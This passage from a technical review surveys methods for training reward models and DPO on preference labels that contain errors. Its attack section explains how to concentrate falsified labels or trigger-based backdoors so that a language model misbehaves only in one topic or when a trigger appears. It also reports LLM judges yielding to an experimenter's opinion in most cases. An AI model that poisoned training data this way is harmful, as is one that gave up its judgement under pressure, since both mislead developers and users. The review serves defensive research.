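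Luo and colleagues prove that the method recovers both the preferences and the detectable flips when rewards are a weighted sum of known features and the first fit points in roughly the right direction. They note that the proof does not cover their language-model experiments.

Their simulations show how much the kind of error matters. The rewards were weighted sums of features, so the angle between the learned and true weights measures errors in the ranking. A separate measure, relative error, also counts mistakes in the size of the gaps. The figures for random and feature-dependent flips are averages over flip rates from 10 to 40%, and those for flips on clear preferences use rates of 5 and 10%:

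| Flips and measure | Plain DPO | Forward correction | RW-DPO | Error-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, relative error | 0.632 | 0.385 | 0.381 | 0.162 |
| Random, angle | 0.383 | 0.374 | 0.378 | 0.150 |
| Feature-dependent, angle | 0.591 | 0.571 | 0.566 | 0.153 |
| On clear preferences only, angle | 0.150 | 0.093 | 0.092 | 0.078 |

With random flips, both corrections largely undid the flattening and barely changed the ranking. Estimating a weight for every label was hardly better than using one well-chosen flip rate. With feature-dependent flips, RW-DPO closed only about 6% of the gap between plain DPO and training on error-free labels. When the flips were confined to pairs with a true gap of at least 3.5, RW-DPO and the forward correction each closed about 80%.

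RW-DPO's advantage in that last case was in telling flipped labels from correct ones. It flagged 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO and an ℓ1 shift like R³M's both flagged 99% of the flipped labels, but also 15% and 35% of the correct ones, respectively. Dropping the least plausible labels did about as well as RW-DPO, removing 94% of the flipped labels and 0.4% of the correct ones. All the methods were tuned on a fifth of the comparisons, whose labels were guaranteed to be clean, and developers may not have such data.

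### A language-model test with known flips

The most direct test of these methods on text is Luo and colleagues' experiment of October 2026. They reversed a random 10, 20 or 30% of 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons and trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters for two passes through the data. They knew which labels they had flipped but did not give the methods this information. They did give the true flip rate to both conservative DPO, which is label smoothing, and robust DPO, which is the backward correction.

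A separate reward model compared each trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of DPO trained on clean labels, so 50% means equally good. In each cell, the first number is this win rate, and the second is the share of clean test pairs that the trained model ordered correctly. Both are averages over three runs:

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 / 66.7% | 45.9 / 65.5% | 41.7 / 64.8% | 34.5 / 65.3% |
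| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9 / 65.6% | 36.6 / 66.0% | 29.9 / 66.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4 / 65.3% | 46.6 / 64.2% | 40.0 / 64.3% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 / 64.0% | 53.7 / 63.6% | 54.2 / 62.7% | 54.0 / 61.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 / 65.1% | 53.4 / 64.3% | 53.7 / 63.4% | 55.1 / 61.2% |

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO have by far the highest win rates, and flipping 30% of the labels did not lower them. Ranking the methods by accuracy nearly reverses the order. With 30% flips, conservative DPO had the highest accuracy on clean pairs but the worst win rate, while PLC-DPO and RW-DPO were each about 4 percentage points less accurate than plain DPO.

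We would expect this result from label smoothing because it flattens the targets. With 30% flips and α = 0.3, a 99% preference gets a target of only 58%, so training does little to move the language model away from its starting point. Its ranking doesn't get worse, and may improve slightly because the network memorises fewer wrong labels. A smaller β might recover some of the lost win rate.

With 10% of the comparisons flipped, robust DPO regained about 85% of the win rate that plain DPO lost, but with 30% flipped it regained only about 35%. Its accuracy was no better than plain DPO's, so there is no sign that it ranked the answers better. As in Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' own experiment, the gain may come from changing the model more in the same number of steps.

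PLC-DPO's win rate can't be due to finding flipped labels. When Luo and colleagues applied its formula to the final models, 10, 20 and 30% of the weight it placed on reversed labels fell on labels that really were flipped, exactly the shares that random choice would give. The formula selects pairs with low margins, whether or not their labels are wrong, and pushes those margins lower, so it exaggerates distinctions that the model already makes.

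RW-DPO's weights did distinguish flipped labels from correct ones to some extent. The method flagged 30 to 31% of the flipped labels and 11 to 13% of the correct ones. Half of its flags were right at a 30% flip rate, but only about a quarter were right at 10%.

That is too little to explain the win rates. At the highest flip rate, discarding every flagged label would lower the share of wrong labels among the rest from 30% to about 26%. Judging by its other results, plain DPO would win about 38% of the time with 26% of labels wrong, whereas RW-DPO won 55.1%. This calculation somewhat understates the flags' effect, because the flagged labels are those that conflict most with the model's ranking and would otherwise influence training most. But if the flags had corrected the ranking, accuracy should have risen as well.

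A likelier explanation is that RW-DPO and PLC-DPO speed up training. With no flipped labels, after one pass through the data, RW-DPO had a win rate of 48.8% and PLC-DPO 48.5%, while plain DPO had 37.8% and needed the second pass to reach 50%. When a method removes the labels that contradict the model's current predictions, the remaining labels raise its margins faster. Flips also still hurt both methods after one pass, lowering their win rates to about 32% when 30% of the labels were wrong.

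The choice of judge may also contribute to the conflict between the two measures. Accuracy measures agreement with UltraFeedback's own labels, but Cho and colleagues found that the reward model that judged the answers disagrees with 22.9% of those labels. A model's answers can therefore score higher with the reward model even as its accuracy falls. Training plain DPO for longer, or with a smaller β, would show how much of the lead over it comes from correcting labels rather than from faster training.

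## Comparisons falsified on purpose

An attacker can concentrate false labels on a single subject, whereas careless annotators spread their mistakes over everything they label. This can reverse a reward model's ranking on that subject, even with a share of false labels that would be too small to matter if spread evenly. Defences that rely on the overall flip rate don't repair the reversal.

### A few false labels in one place

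Suppose one topic makes up 3% of the comparisons, and 90% of honest labels on each of its pairs favour the same output. An attacker reverses 2% of all the labels in the dataset, every one of them within this topic. Two thirds of the topic's labels are then false, and the share favouring the better output falls from 90% to

⅓ × 0.9 + ⅔ × 0.1 = 36.7%

With plenty of labels, the reward model learns the following margins in favour of the better output:

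| Flips and training | Margin |
|---|---|
| No flips | 2.20 |
| 2% flips spread over all topics, ordinary training | 2.03 |
| 2% flips in one topic, ordinary training | −0.55 |
| The same, label smoothing at α = 0.1 | −0.43 |
| The same, correction with ε = 0.02 | −0.57 |

The last three rows all have the wrong order. Smoothing weakens the error by about a fifth but doesn't remove it. The correction strengthens the error slightly, because the recorded majority is false here and the correction moves the recorded share further from one half. The absolute error would do worst, since it follows the majority and keeps pushing the margin down without limit.

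Correcting with the topic's own flip rate of two thirds would recover the true margin of 2.20, but that rate can't be worked out from the labels. The recorded labels would look the same if 90% of honest labels favoured the other output and only a third of all labels had been flipped. Methods that search for labels that disagree with the model's predictions would mostly flag the honest ones.

The damage is also hard to see in an overall accuracy figure. Reversing the order throughout the topic lowers accuracy on a clean test set by 2.4 percentage points. If the test set contains the same false labels, the reward model trained on the false labels scores 0.8 points higher than a correct one. Rechecking labels topic by topic works much better, because a trusted annotator would agree with about 8 of 20 recorded labels in the attacked topic, compared with about 16 of 20 in a topic that was not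 attacked.

These figures treat the topic in isolation. A network that scores quality using the same features on every topic might be somewhat less affected by the falsified labels, because honest labels on the other 97% of the data also shape those features.

### Random flips and chosen flips at the same rate

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) compared defences against both kinds of flip. They ran DPO on 160,000 comparisons from the SHP dataset, training only a final layer on top of fixed text representations. They reversed 30% of the labels in three ways: at random, on the pairs where a flip would change training most, and on pairs chosen to steer the model towards a particular target.

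Their measure is the KL divergence from a DPO model trained on clean labels, computed over 100 candidate answers per prompt. Lower is better:

| Method | Clean labels | Random flips | Largest-effect flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Backward correction with the true rate | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | near 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Dropping 30% of pairs | 0.018 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
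| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

The backward correction removed three quarters of the damage from random flips, but it did far worse than no defence when the flips were chosen deliberately, even though the assumed rate of 30% was exactly right. The worked example may explain this result. If two thirds of the labels in a region are false, a correction with ε = 0.3 pushes the margin there further in the wrong direction, from −0.55 to −1.61. Dr. DPO fails for a related reason. It gives less weight to labels that conflict with the model's predictions, so once the model has learned the false labels, the true ones count for less.

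Yang and colleagues drop the pairs whose answers differ most in their features, without trying to guess which labels are false. An honest label pulls the margin Δ up with a force of σ(−Δ), and a reversed label pulls it down with a force of σ(Δ). These forces always add up to 1, so a flip changes the pull on the margin by the same amount whatever the model has learned. How far the flip moves the model then depends only on how much the two answers' features differ, which developers can calculate before training.

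When the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that the defence drops, dropping them removed every false label. The remaining distance of 0.018 comes from losing 30% of the data. The targeted flips overlapped with the dropped pairs by only 42%, and dropping those pairs did slightly more harm than good.

WDPO, which penalises movement away from the reference model, has a distance from the clean model of about 0.1 in every column, including the one with clean labels. Its result hardly depends on the labels, so it has probably learned little from them, even though it looks like the safest choice under targeted flips. A simpler penalty on movement had a similar effect, cutting the distance under targeted flips from 0.289 to 0.130. Dropping pairs as well brought it to 0.118, but with random flips the same combination was worse than plain DPO, at 0.092.

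Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, tested a loss similar to label smoothing. It adds ρ times the margin, but only when the margin is positive. It therefore has the same ceiling as smoothing with α = ρ, but labels that contradict the model's prediction keep their full effect on training. Jian and Yang trained a 1-billion-parameter language model and measured its accuracy on clean test pairs.

The backward correction again did best with random flips. When the flipped pairs were those with the clearest winners, Dr. DPO did well at low flip rates and TPO did best at higher ones. Since this is a gain in accuracy, TPO must have improved the order of some pairs. Its margin penalty may not explain the whole gain, because TPO also perturbs the prompts during training and gives more weight to the groups of examples with the highest loss.

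### How much false data changes a language model

An attacker needs to falsify much less data if the model only has to misbehave when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in the prompt. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) found that 0.5% of the data was enough for this kind of attack on a DPO-trained model. Changing the model's behaviour in general took about 25%, even with carefully selected pairs.

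A trigger is the extreme case of the worked example. Honest prompts almost never contain it, so nearly all labels on prompts that do are false, even if those prompts are a tiny share of the dataset. If 90% of honest labels would favour one answer and every label is reversed, ordinary training gives that answer a margin of −2.20. Smoothing at α = 0.1 only raises the margin to −1.52.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of triggers on 22 language models. In one set of tests, they altered the text of 3% of the helpful and harmless comparisons to promote a brand or a political subject, without reversing any labels. Averaged over four such subjects, the rise in mentions ranged from under 1 percentage point for one model to 82 for another. Larger models weren't consistently safer. Without the trigger, most models behaved almost exactly like ones trained on clean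 data, so testers who didn't use the trigger would find nothing wrong.

Fu and colleagues also varied the share of altered data from 0.01% to 5%. On their fitted curves, each additional percentage point multiplied the number of mentions by 1.8 to 6.2, depending on the model and the subject. They conclude that even a minimal amount of altered data can change a model substantially. Their curves only partly support this, since altering 0.1% of the data would raise mentions by a fifth at most.

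A further test compared loss functions on a 7-billion-parameter model, using false labels meant to make its answers less helpful or less harmless when the trigger appeared. Quality dropped by an average of 30.0 points with DPO and 28.6 with the backward correction. The smallest drop was 22.7 points, with identity preference optimisation (IPO), which pushes every margin towards a fixed target instead of letting it grow.

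IPO's advantage is less clear than it looks, because some of the damage from the false labels may have spread to ordinary prompts instead of disappearing. When the trigger was absent, the false labels shifted answer quality by an average of 11.6 points with IPO, compared with 6.5 with DPO.

Falsified comparisons can also do damage without lowering a model's general ability. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) used 2,000 comparisons, 10% of them poisoned, to plant false information in a model trained with DPO. The model repeated the false information in some of its answers, but its score on a general knowledge test didn't change significantly.

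None of these experiments on falsified text tested label smoothing. The closest substitutes are TPO and IPO, which also limit margins.

### What a guarantee can promise

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) proves guarantees against an attacker who inspects a finished dataset and changes up to a share ε of the pairs in any way, including the clips themselves. To find the reward that best explains the most plausible 1 − ε of the pairs, the algorithm alternates between fitting the reward and dropping the pairs that fit worst. If the data cover some behaviours poorly, it also keeps a set of plausible rewards and chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across them.

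The proofs assume that developers know ε, that honest annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that both the rewards and the way the environment changes are linear in known features. The error is the true reward lost relative to a good policy. How it grows with ε depends on coverage, meaning how well the clips represent the behaviours that matter. Ignoring constants, the bounds are:

| What the data must cover | Growth of the error | At ε = 1% | At ε = 0.01% |
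|---|---|---|---|
| Every direction in the feature space | Almost ε | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| The good policy, by a measure called the generalised coverage ratio | √ε | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| The good policy, by a measure called the relative condition number | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.1 |

To halve the bound, the share of false comparisons, ε, has to fall to a half, a quarter or a sixteenth of its size, depending on which bound applies. Collecting more data at the same ε doesn't lower the bound. If comparisons are instead flipped at random at a known rate, more data shrinks the error towards zero.

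Better algorithms can't remove this limit entirely. Nika, Mandal and colleagues extended the analysis to several agents in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026). They note that error proportional to ε is already the best possible when learning from corrupted numerical rewards. According to *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025), proofs of such limits carry over to comparisons.

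Even the strongest guarantee is of little use for the attacked topic. Its error bound is proportional to ε/ξ, where ξ measures how well the data cover the least represented direction. If the topic has its own feature and makes up 3% of the data, ξ is at most about 0.03. With ε = 0.02, the ratio is then at least two thirds, which is also the share of false labels in the topic. The constants in front of the ratio make the bound too loose to be useful.

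In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) study M annotators who all judge the same pairs over K rounds. Each annotator's choice probabilities may differ from the ideal ones by a total of ω. The reward lost over all rounds grows as √(K/M) + ω, and no algorithm can do better, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. With 10,000 rounds, four annotators and ω = 20, this comes to 50 + 20 = 70. An algorithm that pools the labels as if they were unbiased can lose as much as ω√K, or 2,000 in this example.

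Adding annotators reduces only the first term of the bound. The bound is also of little use against annotators who are outright hostile. If honest annotators agree 90% of the time, someone who reverses every answer is off by 0.8 per round, which makes ω 8,000.

### A trust value for each annotator

A consistent liar is easier to handle in practice than this bound implies, provided developers know who gave each label. Hosseini and colleagues' method, TriTrust-PBRL, learns a sensitivity k for each annotator together with the reward model. The chance that an annotator prefers the first clip is σ(kΔ), where Δ is the first clip's score minus the second's.

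If the first clip scores 2 points higher and an annotator's trust value k is currently zero, choosing the first clip raises k and choosing the second lowers it by the same amount. Over many pairs, k becomes positive for reliable annotators, stays near zero for random ones and turns negative for hostile ones. A negative k reverses the annotator's labels, which makes them useful evidence. The method also rescales the trust values so that the largest has an absolute value of 1, and reduces the weight of annotators whose trust is close to zero.

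The labels alone cannot show which group of annotators is lying, because changing the sign of every score and every k leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Three reliable annotators and one liar therefore produce the same data as three liars and one reliable annotator would if the true scores were reversed. No amount of data can separate the two explanations, and an agent trained on the wrong one would pursue what people dislike.

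Hosseini and colleagues settle the matter by starting with equal trust in everyone and a score of zero for every clip. The first training steps then amount to ordinary training on the pooled labels, so the larger group sets the direction, and the trust values reinforce it. In simulations with 200 runs per row, the learned reward pointed the right way this often:

| Annotators | Scores start at zero | Scores start large and random |
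|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 hostile | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 hostile | 0% | 62.5% |

In simulations with ten annotators, the method succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered hostile ones, and failed when the hostile ones outnumbered them. Every annotator labelled the same number of pairs. If some annotators label many more pairs than others, the result probably depends more on which group supplies more labels than on which group has more people.

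Hosseini and colleagues compared TriTrust with PEBBLE, RIME and Heo and colleagues' mixup method on three control tasks, with four annotators who each labelled different pairs. When one of the four was hostile, TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time on Sweep-Into, compared with 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. RIME succeeded about half as often as TriTrust, and the other two methods stayed near zero. On Cheetah, TriTrust earned a true reward of about 800, and RIME, the next best, earned about 570. TriTrust also kept a high success rate at opening a door, while PEBBLE's fell sharply.

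When a random annotator replaced the hostile one, the gaps narrowed on Sweep-Into and Cheetah, and TriTrust still did well on the door-opening task. The comparison favours TriTrust because only it used the annotators' identities, but the gains in true reward and task success show that it recovered useful preferences.

On a fourth task, Walker, the team varied the mix of five annotators, and TriTrust was the only method it tested on every mix. With 500 comparisons, two reliable and three random annotators gave a reward of 263. Replacing one random annotator with a hostile one raised it to 533. The team could test this kind of swap in four mixes. It helped in three of them, and the average gain across all four was 98 points, but the advantage was gone by 3,000 comparisons. Each average comes from only five runs per mix, but the direction is as expected.

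A forward correction with a separate flip rate for each annotator was also tested on one mix of two reliable, two random and one hostile annotator. This correction can also represent a hostile annotator, by assigning a flip rate near 1. It learned more slowly than TriTrust, levelled off at about 850 and fell to about 700 late in training, while TriTrust stayed at about 950.

A single trust value per person does not protect against an attacker who lies selectively. In the simulations, an annotator who reversed a random quarter of their answers ended up with slightly positive trust. Suppose one person supplied 10% of the labels in the worked example, including all the false ones. Four fifths of their labels would be honest, so their trust would probably stay positive and the false labels would count as evidence. A separate trust value for each topic wouldn't solve this by itself, because false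 labels are the majority in the attacked topic and would set the direction there.

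## Errors that ordinary annotators make

Researchers know less about the mistakes of ordinary annotators than about simulated ones, partly because honest disagreement is hard to tell from error.

### What agreement figures measure

Asking the same person twice is one way to check for errors. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI-written answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. They did so 58.6% of the time (17 of 29) when they had first called an answer only slightly better, and 74% of the time on the remaining pairs. The lower rate is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

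If each choice departs from a person's usual one with probability e, two choices agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e). Agreement of 68% then means e is 20%. That 20% may not be a flip rate, because a sincere annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry model would be just as inconsistent on pairs with a true gap of 1.4.

Agreement between different people is lower. In Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 crowd workers judged pairs from the helpful and harmless dataset and matched the recorded labels 56.1% of the time. The dataset's own researchers agreed with its annotators on about 63%. Wu infers from the 63% figure that 10 to 15% of the labels are noise, but the formula above gives about 25%, and 33% for the crowd workers. These rates include differences of taste as well as mistakes.

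| Comparison | Agreement | What can lower it besides mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, three days later | 68.0% | Close pairs, changes of mind |
| Same person, slight preferences only | 58.6% | Close pairs, changes of mind |
| Researchers and the dataset's annotators | 63% | Close pairs, differing tastes |
| Crowd workers and recorded labels | 56.1% | Close pairs, differing tastes, errors in the recorded labels |
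| Students and a hand-written reward | About 60% | Close pairs, a formula that misses what people value |

Pang, Zhu and colleagues report in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (2026) that the two answers' ratings differ by less than one point in about half of UltraFeedback's comparisons. They trained a language model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three levels of difficulty, and the results got worse as the answers got closer in rating. But the closest pairs were useful when the model was instead trained to imitate the preferred answer. A comparison can therefore contain a good answer even when its label is weak evidence of which answer is better.

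Logically inconsistent labels are easy to recognise, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes them. It keeps labels that differ only in degree, as when one annotator rates two answers "good" and "normal" and another rates them "good" and "bad", since both prefer the first answer. Such consistency checks can't resolve cases where two careful people choose different winners. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) treats how often annotators are inconsistent as a sign of whether their answers reflect a real preference at all.

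### Five students and a backflip

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME, their method for filtering out suspicious labels, on real annotators. They recruited five students from unrelated subjects who had no knowledge of robotics and told them only that a simulated one-legged robot should learn to do backflips. Each student gave 100 labels to RIME and 100 to PEBBLE, which has no filter. The clips from the two methods were shuffled together, so the students didn't know which method they were labelling for. The labelling took about five minutes.

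Nearly 40% of the labels contradicted a reward function that experts had written for the task. The agent trained with RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed the one trained with PEBBLE.

This result would be surprising if the errors had been uniform flips. At ε = 0.4, matching clean labels takes about 25 times as much data, so 100 labels would be equivalent to about four clean ones. Cheng and colleagues judged that RIME failed on the Cheetah running task when a scripted teacher reversed 40% of its answers, even with 10,000 labels. The tasks differ, but the students' errors seem to have done less harm than random ones. The students may have erred mostly on clips that hardly differed. They may also have judged backflips sensibly by standards that the experts' formula leaves out, in which case some of the 40% weren't errors.

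The test covered only RIME and PEBBLE, so it gives no evidence about smoothing, loss corrections or mixup. Cheng and colleagues say that the gap between real human errors and those of B-Pref's scripted teachers needs more study.

### Swaps that annotators don't notice

Wu's human study tested whether people would notice if a system reversed their choice. Each of the 50 participants judged 20 pairs of answers. After some pairs, the next page displayed the chosen answer and asked for a reason. Four times per person, it instead displayed the rejected answer, under a heading that identified it as the participant's choice. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for the failure to notice such a switch.

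When the page swapped in the answer a participant had not chosen, participants objected in only 18 of 200 cases. The other 91% of swaps went unnoticed or at least unreported, and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none of their four. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped-in answer as specific and accurate, although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

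The participants had already made their choices when the swap took place, so the 91% is not an error rate for labels. Their written reasons also suggest that many had kept their original view. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, the reason fitted the answer they had actually chosen, and in 21% it fitted the one they had rejected. In another 35.5%, the reason was too vague to match to either answer, such as "Good response. I like it".

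The study shows that annotators can't be relied on to catch recording errors. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that was found only through manual inspection, months after the dataset's release. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.

The sample was small, and the page showed one answer at a time, whereas professional annotators often see both at once. Language models classified the written reasons, though Wu checked their labels for which answer each reason fitted.

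Wu also tested fifteen language models as judges. When told calmly that they had chosen the other answer, nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33% of the time. When the experimenter openly preferred the other answer, the models usually gave in; the median rate across thirteen of them was 91.4%. Judges in an ordinary labelling run don't see anyone else's opinion, so the second result matters less for datasets than for systems in which they do.

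### What swapped labels do to a reward model

For the training study, Wu randomly swapped 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the 160,800 training labels in the helpful and harmless data. Wu then trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, for one pass on each version, and left the test labels unchanged.

The average margin on test pairs halved at 16.3% swaps for the small model and at 32.6% for the large one, according to fitted curves. The small model's accuracy hardly showed the damage, staying above 61% up to 30% swaps. The last column gives the share of test pairs that it ordered differently from a model trained on the original labels:

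| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy, percentage points | Pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11.3% |
| 20% | 2.5 | – |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 43.7% |

The mathematics of uniform flips predicts this flattening. With unlimited data, small margins halve at a flip rate of 25%, while a true gap of 2.7 halves at about 16%. The small model fits this pattern. The large model's margins shrank less than the calculation allows, so after a single pass through the data they must have depended on more than the share of wrong labels.

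The noise also changed the order of many pairs. At 30% swaps, about 12% of the test pairs went from agreeing with the recorded label to contradicting it, while about 8% went the other way. Most of these changes cancel in the accuracy figure. (Two models trained on the same clean labels would also differ on some pairs.)

Answer length accounted for part of the new order. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% were swapped. Even when half the labels were swapped, which left no information about preferences in the data, the small model tended to score longer answers higher.

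Noisy labels flatten a reward model's scores before anyone applies a defence, and a developer who tracks only accuracy can easily miss this. Wu found statistical tests that detect the noise even when only 10% of labels are swapped, but they require several training runs or a reward model known to be clean.

Wu also swapped 30% of the labels selectively. Swapping the labels of the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models and changed the order of 40% of the small model's test pairs. Swapping those with the largest margins left the signal largely intact and changed the order of 23%. If people mostly make mistakes on close pairs, a 30% human error rate would do far more damage than swapping 30% of labels at random.

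Swapped labels can do more damage on clear pairs than on close ones. Suppose a reward model judges answers by a single feature, and the true reward gap between the two answers is 0.5 on 30% of the pairs, 1.5 on 40% and 3 on the remaining 30%. With unlimited labels, swapping the labels on the closest pairs shrinks the learned gaps by about 12%, while swapping them on the clearest pairs reverses the whole ranking. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, flipping labels on pairs with very different answers also did more damage than flipping labels at random.

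Real networks use many features, and a reward model can be unsure about a pair even when one answer is better. It may not yet have learned what distinguishes the two, in which case reversing the label would do more harm than the calculation suggests. Until someone repeats the experiment, it's unclear how far the result applies to human errors on answers that really are close.

**Choosing the best of several answers.** Wu used each reward model to select the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the selected answers with the reward model trained on the original labels. When that same model made the selection, the average score was 0.335 higher than for a random choice. When the model trained with 50% swaps made it, the gain was close to zero. Flattening the scores can't by itself change which answer scores highest, so the loss must come from a worse ranking.

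The highest score from every reward model rose as the number of answers grew, even for the model trained on 50% swaps. This happens with any scoring function, however poor, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two. Rising scores are therefore no evidence that a reward model works. The size of the loss is less certain, because the judge was also trained on imperfect labels and naturally gave high scores to the answers it chose.

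### Errors that depend on what is in the clips

Li and colleagues tested RIME on control tasks with the feature-dependent flips introduced earlier, and with hybrids that targeted pairs meeting two conditions, such as similar clips on which the reward model was also uncertain. They also used a second measure of similarity, based on a network that compresses each clip into a short list of numbers. They tested flip rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40% on three walking and running tasks and three robot-arm tasks, with five runs of each.

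These are the average true rewards at a flip rate of 30% on two of the tasks:

| Flipped labels | Cheetah, RIME | Cheetah, PEBBLE | Button press, RIME | Button press, PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 473 | 466 | 2,782 | 259 |
| Similar clips | 381 | 399 | 1,306 | 744 |
| Large differences in force or movement | 440 | 307 | 3,477 | 290 |
| Least certain pairs | 182 | 322 | 865 | 518 |
| Similar and uncertain | 295 | 514 | 1,124 | 513 |

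On the button task, RIME scored over ten times as high as PEBBLE with uniform flips, but only about twice as high when the flips fell on similar or uncertain pairs. On Cheetah, RIME scored lower than PEBBLE with those flips. RIME detects labels that strongly contradict the reward model, and a flip on an uncertain pair contradicts it only slightly. On the button task, RIME handled errors tied to large movements better than uniform ones, perhaps because those errors follow a pattern that the filter can detect.

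Li and colleagues conclude that methods without denoising can outperform RIME in most settings. They compared it with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, which rewards exploration where the reward model is uncertain. RIME did not come first in 94% of the settings on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. But four equally good methods would each miss first place 75% of the time, so only the Cheetah result counts against RIME. RIME's final average beat PEBBLE's in 13 of 32 settings on Cheetah, 21 on Walker and 28 on Quadruped. A filter built for uniform flips therefore loses much of its advantage when errors have a pattern, but it is usually still better than no filter.

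Li and colleagues also tested a more realistic source of errors by having language models that can read images choose between pictures of a cart balancing a pole. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, was wrong 45.8% of the time. The agent trained on its choices still scored −201, where 0 is perfect, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was flipped at random. Most of the wrong choices were between nearly identical pictures, where the order hardly matters. On a harder football task, the models were wrong 30 to 46% of the time, and none of the agents learned to score a goal.

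If developers know that errors fall on similar clips, they can drop the most similar pairs. On Walker, this improved on RIME at every flip rate when the share dropped matched the true rate. Keeping only the less similar half helped at flip rates of 30% and 40%. Few developers would know this much about their annotators' mistakes.

Li and colleagues didn't test label smoothing, loss corrections, robust losses or mixup. They also left out TREND, a method in which three reward models check one another's labels, because its code isn't public. A correction that assumes every label is equally likely to be flipped would probably fit ordinary annotators' errors badly, because the average flip rate is too high for the clear pairs.

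### Cleaning real datasets

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning the comparisons used to train language models. They added no errors to the four datasets they used. Each method selected comparisons to remove or labels to reverse, and a language model with 8 billion parameters then trained on the result, mostly with DPO. A separate reward model scored its answers. The table shows average scores for some of the methods, with training on the uncleaned data in the first and last rows:

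| Treatment | Helpful and harmless | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning, DPO | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove labels that GPT-4o disputes | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Reverse labels that GPT-4o disputes | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Remove labels that most of six reward models dispute | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse labels that most of six reward models dispute | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
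| Keep only the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| No cleaning, robust DPO | 4.24 | 3.66 | 4.90 | 5.81 |

Removing suspicious comparisons worked better than reversing them in all of these cases. If the errors were simply flips that the judges found reliably, reversal should do at least as well because it keeps more data. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 comparisons that the six reward models disputed. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any details. The answers were generic or invented, and neither label would have been much use. On the helpful and harmless data, GPT-4o and the six reward models often disagreed when both answers encouraged harmful behaviour.

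All the loss corrections assume that each pair has a right order and that some labels reverse it, but pairs like these have no right order to restore. Robust DPO, which uses the backward correction, scored lower than DPO on all four uncleaned datasets. This gives no sign that the correction helps with the errors in real data, though it doesn't prove that the correction did harm, since the two losses may need different settings.

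Better labels can't fully explain the gains from cleaning. The method that keeps the most complex prompts doesn't use the labels, yet it scored higher than no cleaning on three of the four datasets. When GPT-4o compared the answers, this method had the highest win rate on two of the datasets. The six reward models may also share biases with the seventh, which scored the results.

Yeh and Li point out that nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong, so they couldn't count how many errors each method found or how many correct labels it discarded. Some of the discarded labels may have been a minority's honest opinion.

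### When people want different things

Suppose 60% of people firmly prefer short answers, 40% firmly prefer long ones, and everyone labels honestly. A reward model trained on many such labels learns a margin of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for the short answer, which correctly predicts a 60% chance that the next person will choose it. The margin is small because people really disagree, so correcting for the supposed noise would make the prediction worse. For example, a forward correction with ε = 0.2 raises the margin to 0.69.

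Smoothing can be appropriate in this case. When each pair has only one label, α = 0.4 turns a label favouring the short answer into a target of 60%, which matches the population. But the same α is wrong for pairs on which everyone agrees, and if the network averages over many similar pairs, smoothing lowers its prediction from 60% to 52%.

Asking several people about each pair avoids the need to guess α. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses the annotators' votes as soft labels, so a pair with three votes to two gets targets of 0.6 and 0.4. With five votes, the share is typically off by about 22 percentage points on a divided pair like this one, but the errors average out over many similar pairs. The paper compares models trained this way with models that learn only the majority's choice and models that predict both an average score and a spread for each answer.

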